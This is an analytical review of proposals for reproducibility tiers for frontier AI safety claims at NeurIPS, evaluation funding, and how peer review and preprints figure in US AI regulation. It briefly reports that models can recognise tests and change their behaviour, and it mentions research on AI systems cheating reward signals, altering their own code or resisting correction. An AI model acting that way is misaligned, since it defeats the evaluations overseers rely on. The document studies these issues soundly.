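Four computer scientists at Oxford have proposed that NeurIPS require more evidence from authors who say that an advanced AI model is safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite a 2025 index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

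Their rule would cover claims that could influence governments, technical standards or purchasing decisions. The paper would also have to concern a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or report a test of a dangerous capability such as autonomous hacking. A score such as "the model refused 94% of harmful prompts" would not count on its own, but it would if the authors used it to argue that the developer should release the model or has done enough to reduce the risk.

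Authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it and the test conditions, such as whether they tested the finished product or a version with its safeguards removed. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers.

| Tier | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Test prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, or suitable substitutes | The full result |
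| Controlled | Private access for a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | A strong but qualified result |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Context only, not that the model is safe enough to release |

One paper could contain three kinds of claims, each treated differently. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a company reports in a paper that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons. A confidential panel would check that claim. The company's results on a public test, reported in the same paper, would need public evidence. The company could also mention 90 days of use without a worsening pattern of incidents, but only as background.

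NeurIPS would begin by adding five questions to its author checklist. In the second year, it would try out a panel of five to seven people on at most five papers. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their tier, and NeurIPS could desk-reject papers whose authors claimed secrecy in bad faith.

### Secrecy, security and incentives

Some evaluations contain information that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that their rule does not require anyone to publish this information. Medical ethics boards already examine confidential patient data, and cleared experts review classified research. The panel would state publicly whether the evidence was adequate. Other researchers would still have to trust the panel, so this is closer to an audit than to ordinary reproducibility. But it would be better than relying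 on the developer alone.

A confidential panel could leak the material or come under the influence of the companies it checks. The proposal limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, and excludes anyone who has collaborated with the submitting organisation in the past five years. It also calls for a log of who opened each file. But few people understand these tests, and some of the best qualified work for institutes that have already evaluated the companies' models. The rule could exclude these experts if joint testing counts as collaboration, and critics may doubt their independence if it doesn't.

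Companies could also stop submitting safety claims to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues think that peer review gives companies a legitimacy they cannot get from their own reports, and that refusing to show evidence even to a confidential panel would be informative. That legitimacy plausibly matters to researchers who want academic recognition, but a company can leave the claim out of its conference paper and put it in a system card, which NeurIPS does not control. The rule would therefore improve the papers it covers but miss many of the claims that companies use to justify a release.

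A repeatable test can still mislead. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A second team that runs the same test may get the same falsely reassuring answer because the model recognises the test again. The proposed statement of test conditions would make this limit clear, but researchers would need a different experiment to find out how the model behaves outside the test.

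The first stage of the plan needs no secure facilities, and funders could use it without waiting for NeurIPS. An applicant who cites a system card could list the claims the project depends on, the public evidence for them, and who outside the company has seen the rest of the evidence. Assessors would then know which parts of the proposal require trusting the company.

### Paying for evaluations and publishing them

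Open Philanthropy's separate call for work on capability evaluations, which had closed by April 2025, supported some of the checks that reviewers cannot do. Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests of dangerous abilities, research on how to interpret the results, and better outside access to models. It warned that developers have a conflict of interest when they alone report on their models, because they have an incentive to play down the risks.

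Open Philanthropy required that applicants' new tests be relevant to a catastrophic risk, examine AI systems that act on their own, measure the ability they claimed to measure, be hard enough to remain useful as models improve, and follow good scientific practice. None of these five criteria required a peer-reviewed paper. As part of good scientific practice, Open Philanthropy suggested keeping some test items private and comparing scores on the public and private items. METR did a similar check on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can understand such a comparison without seeing the private items.

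Open Philanthropy also judged earlier grants by whether evaluators used the results. Evaluators had already used several benchmarks from its 2023 call to test new models before release. The British and American government institutes, for example, had used LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking.

Open Philanthropy was interested in methods that would let a developer prove it had run an outsider's test on a particular model without handing the model over. It acknowledged that these methods would need significant breakthroughs. They could show that a reported score came from the right model, but not that the test was good. When the funding call closed, Open Philanthropy directed applicants to its general programme on AI governance.

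Researchers with a new evaluation can submit it to NeurIPS's track for evaluations and datasets, though the track requires working code, which may be a problem if the test contains dangerous material. The Alignment Journal is a poor alternative for most of this work because its editors decline benchmark and dataset papers without review, as well as studies of attacks and defences that do not engage with theory. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in advanced models if the results test a more general claim. METR's original paper would probably have been too close to a benchmark, but a general account of when the time humans take on a task is a good measure of its difficulty for AI might have a better chance.

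A team could publish its evaluation at NeurIPS and later submit a longer paper to the journal on what such tests can establish. The journal considers substantial expansions of conference papers and lists new theoretical results among the additions that might be enough.

Routine measurements are harder to publish. A report that applies an existing test to the latest model offers little novelty for a conference and no new theory for the Alignment Journal, yet it may contain what a funder or government most wants to know. METR publishes its measurements on its own website, where anyone can check them. A funder that relies on them could pay an outside statistician to examine the code whenever the method changes, and a few software engineers to inspect a sample of the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

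## How review status affects the use of safety research by governments

Few officials can check a safety evaluation themselves, so they may take peer review as a sign that someone competent has checked it. If so, unreviewed research is easier for governments to ignore. Members of the US Congress complained about unreviewed safety research in 2023, and a 2025 executive order made peer review part of the US government's definition of good science. Yet people who write to US regulators about AI cite preprints almost as often as reviewed papers, and there is little evidence on whether the regulators object.

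### A complaint from Congress

In late 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would fund research by outside organisations. On 14 December, members of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about a planned partnership with RAND, a large think tank. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they objected that NIST had not announced a competitive process for its grants.

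The members also criticised the research that NIST might pay for. In passages released by Rep. Foushee's office (2023), they called AI safety findings "often self-referential" and said the work suffered because researchers had not revised it in response to expert criticism. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* also quoted their complaint that organisations "cite research that has failed to go through robust review processes". The letter did not name RAND, but DailyAI inferred from a reference to one of RAND's reports that the members had RAND in mind.

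The legislators' letter to NIST shows that unreviewed work can damage the field's reputation with them, but it does not show how much. They were also worried about how NIST would choose its partners, and publishing RAND's report in a journal would not have resolved that concern. In the published passages, they criticise the field's general practices but do not ask NIST to disregard any particular result.

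Peer review would also have addressed only some of the members' complaints. They objected to irreproducible research, secrecy, and evaluation methods that lack "construct validity", meaning that a test does not measure what it is supposed to. A conference reviewer may notice that a test is invalid, but can do little about corporate secrecy, which Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) also listed among the pitfalls the members wanted NIST to avoid.

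Safety researchers could answer that experts do criticise their work, but in public comments rather than confidential reviews. After the letter, for example, outsiders reanalysed the data behind METR's time horizons, and METR published a correction without any journal being involved. But a congressional aide would have to find those discussions, work out which critics were qualified and check whether METR had responded. Journal acceptance is much easier to find and explain, even though it may reflect less scrutiny.

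Opponents of a policy can also object that a study supporting it is only an unreviewed preprint, without finding anything wrong with the study. An official who does not know the field may struggle to answer.

### Peer review in the American definition of good science

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, contrast two official statements about evidence. In 2021, President Biden committed federal agencies to making decisions "guided by the best available science and data". Under that wording, an official could rely on a preprint if nothing better existed. President Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum in January 2025 and signed a new order on scientific standards that May.

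The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* defines gold standard science as work that meets a list of conditions, including being "reproducible", "transparent", "communicative of error and uncertainty" and "subject to unbiased peer review". Trump gave the head of his science office 30 days to issue guidance on how agencies should apply the definition when they conduct and manage their scientific activities.

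"Subject to" peer review could mean that reviewers have already approved the work or that it is open to their review. A preprint awaiting a decision from NeurIPS would not meet the first definition but might meet the second. A forum post that its author never intends to submit would probably meet neither, unless an agency counted critical comments as peer review.

The other conditions can favour unreviewed work. METR is open about the error and uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, for example, although no conference reviews the updates. A reviewed paper about a closed model may stop being reproducible when the developer withdraws that model. An agency that insisted on every condition would therefore have to reject some reviewed safety research along with the preprints. The definition does not rank the conditions, so an official who wants to use or dismiss a study can often find one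 that supports doing so.

Agencies can apply different standards for different purposes. The NIH, for example, accepts preprints as products of its grants. Crediting a researcher for a preprint is less risky than basing a binding regulation on it, particularly if a company might challenge the regulation in court.

### What commenters send to regulators

When a US agency proposes a regulation, it normally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and consider them before making a final decision. Agencies also ask for comments while they are still gathering information. Anyone can write in, and the agency keeps the comments in a public file called a docket. Tran and colleagues used these files to find out what evidence people submit about AI.

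The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and chose 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left 2,664 comments.

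A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations. Because commenters cite sources through links, footnotes or reference lists, the researchers wrote separate instructions for each style. They tested the model on 101 documents they had annotated by hand. About 82% of the sentences it identified as citing a source did cite one, and it found about 90% of all the sentences that cited a source. It was slightly less accurate with links and references. To decide whether a paper was a preprint, the researchers compared the date of the comment with the date of any reviewed publication. A manual check of 180 papers showed that they had classified 169 correctly.

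Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). This figure leaves out 913 of the 5,364 such citations that Tran and colleagues identified. Including them would put the preprint share between 35%, if all 913 were to reviewed papers, and 52%, if all were to preprints. Either way, preprints are a large part of the research that regulators receive.

The 1,867 citations were to 921 different preprints, 401 of which (43.5%) had since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. This share will probably rise, since many of the preprints were recent when commenters cited them. A regulator who refused all 921 would have excluded several hundred papers that reviewers eventually accepted, often too late to be cited in the same consultation.

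The preprint share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations. After adjusting for comment length and for differences between individual organisations and dockets, the researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter, but they could have missed one. For example, their estimate for government commenters is compatible with odds of citing a preprint anywhere from about a fifth of those for businesses to slightly higher.

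Unreviewed evidence has been associated with industry lobbying in other fields. Tran and colleagues cite research by Hemmerich and colleagues on American tobacco regulation, which found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on unreviewed sources and sources with conflicts of interest. In AI, however, a regulator can't infer much about a commenter's interests from their use of a preprint.

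The study is itself an unreviewed preprint, and it has at least one unexplained inconsistency that a reviewer would probably question. The text describes 40 dockets, but a table of statistical results lists 26.

### Company documents and self-citation

Preprints are only part of the unreviewed material that regulators receive. The table shows all the sources that Tran and colleagues classified.

| Type of source | Citations | Share of total |
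|---|---|---|
| Websites | 14,403 | 54.3% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20.2% |
| Government resources | 5,095 | 19.2% |
| Legal sources | 1,678 | 6.3% |

The cited websites include news articles, company blog posts and technical reports. A system card on a developer's site or a LessWrong post would probably count as a website, whereas a company report on arXiv would count as a research article. Only about one citation in ten was to a paper the researchers classified as peer-reviewed. Laws and government statistics don't need peer review, but many of the claims on websites have had no independent check.

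The researchers also looked at how often organisations cited their own work, which is relevant to the congressional complaint about self-reference. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis did so at least once. Thirty-eight of them, including civil society groups, universities, trade associations and businesses, made 54.8% of all self-citations. The dockets cover AI policy in general, so these figures do not show whether safety researchers cite one another more than other people do.

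When businesses cited their own research papers, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. A regulator is therefore more likely to be reading unreviewed work when a company supports its position with its own paper than when a university does. Tran and colleagues present this as a pattern for further study. The business figure is based on 117 self-citations, and its margin of error, from 55.1% to 72.2%, assumes they are independent, although a few firms may have supplied many of them.

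### Sending evidence is different from persuading

Commenters of every type cite preprints, which suggests that they don't expect regulators to dismiss such work. But this is weak evidence of what regulators believe, because adding a preprint to a reference list takes almost no effort, and commenters may choose it because it is free to read while the journal version is not.

Tran and colleagues did not measure how the evidence affected officials. They describe a survey by Topazian and colleagues of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This suggests that regulators might consider a useful preprint, but it does not show how they would treat the same data if a journal had approved it.

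An agency's citation of a comment does not prove that the comment changed anyone's mind. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. He argued that agencies often acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. If so, officials may prefer to cite reviewed papers in that record even when a preprint influenced them more.

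Peer review may affect governments' use of safety research less than politics does. Tran and colleagues also cite Furnas and colleagues, who compared the research used by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. A safety paper in a good journal could therefore still reach policymakers on only one side.

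### Preprints in academic work on AI policy

Officials also learn about AI from academic papers, which have come to rely on preprints. The table shows the share of papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint, recalculated from the annual counts. It covers papers in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, that contain the keywords "AI" and "policy".

| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
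|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| 2021 | 44% | 31% | 41% |
| 2023 | 50% | 41% | 45% |
| 2024 | 38% | 38% | 42% |

Citing preprints became common in all three regions, although the American share then fell in 2024. The pandemic and the release of ChatGPT are possible causes of the growth, but annual totals cannot separate their effects from those of other changes in AI over those years. The American share also fell in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

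The keywords are also a poor way to find research on government. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions, so the search may have included technical papers, which cite arXiv heavily. Tran and colleagues describe an increase from 5% to 40% in "AI policy documents" and say their own 41.9% nearly matches it. But the earlier figures are the share of academic papers that cite at least one preprint, even if the paper has 80 references. The 41.9% is the share of all research citations that go to preprints, which is a much stricter measure.

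Reliance on unreviewed preprints has also spread well beyond AI. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, linked six preprint servers to a large database of references and examined citations from long-established journals. At the peak in 2021, nearly one in five journal articles cited at least one preprint. A growing share of these citations went to preprints that had not gone on to be published in a journal. Neither the larger supply of preprints, nor faster publishing, nor a few very popular papers explained this shift.

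A government that accepts only reviewed articles will still depend on some unreviewed claims. The reviewers of a policy article may have checked its argument but not the preprint that supplied a key number. An official who relies on that number should trace it to its source, especially if several reviewed articles took it from the same preprint.

### What a review of reviewed papers leaves out

Governments often ask for a literature survey before they act, and whoever writes it has to decide whether to include preprints. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is an example of a survey that mostly leaves them out. It covers the risks that safety researchers study and the solutions they propose.

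They searched Web of Science and Scopus, another index of academic publications, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search produced 2,666 papers. To catch important work that the databases missed, they also followed citations, starting from 11 influential papers, and added 117 more. After screening, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the main risk each addressed.

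The largest group of papers was about problems with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers failing when some training data are wrongly labelled. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including AI systems changing their own code, cheating their reward signals or resisting correction. It also included papers on human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety covers far more than existential risk and continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and other technology.

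Their evidence is good evidence that a large reviewed literature on AI safety exists, and that the field is more than forum posts. It is much weaker evidence of how researchers divide their attention, because those most worried about undesirable behaviour are also among the most likely to publish on arXiv or LessWrong. The word "robust" also brings in many machine-learning papers by people who may not think of themselves as safety researchers.

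Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their focus on reviewed work "inherently excludes a significant portion of the AI safety landscape", including work on arXiv, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They also note that researchers at AI companies produce new work daily. They recovered some preprints by following citations from influential papers, but this method favours work that is already well known.

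The survey's search closed on 1 November 2023, so it also could not have found later research on how language models behave in safety evaluations, whether reviewed or not. An official reading the survey in 2026 would need to allow for both this cutoff and the exclusion of preprints. A new search of the same databases could find later papers but would still miss the forum posts.

A government could ask for two sets of findings, one based only on reviewed papers and one that also includes preprints and company reports. If both support the same conclusion, officials need not worry much about review status. If a conclusion depends on the unreviewed papers, the government can pay specialists to check those few papers before it acts. Including everything on arXiv would be impractical, so the people compiling the findings would also have to state how they chose which unreviewed papers to read.

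### Testing whether officials discount preprints

Researchers could use the dockets to test whether officials treat preprints differently. Each of the 40 led to a response, and some of the resulting reports and guidance documents presumably have reference lists. A researcher could take comments that cited both a preprint and a reviewed paper on the same question, then check which the agency later cited. Officials may already have known the more famous paper, so the researcher would need to account for how widely others had cited each one before the comment.

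A researcher could get a clearer answer by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for grant assessors. Two groups of officials would read the same safety evaluation, labelled as a preprint for one group and as an accepted article for the other. The sample should include technical staff at an agency like NIST and aides to legislators. The label would probably affect technical staff less, because they could examine the methods themselves. The researcher could also give some officials the preprint with a short, signed criticism by an outside expert, to see whether that reassured them as much as a journal's acceptance.
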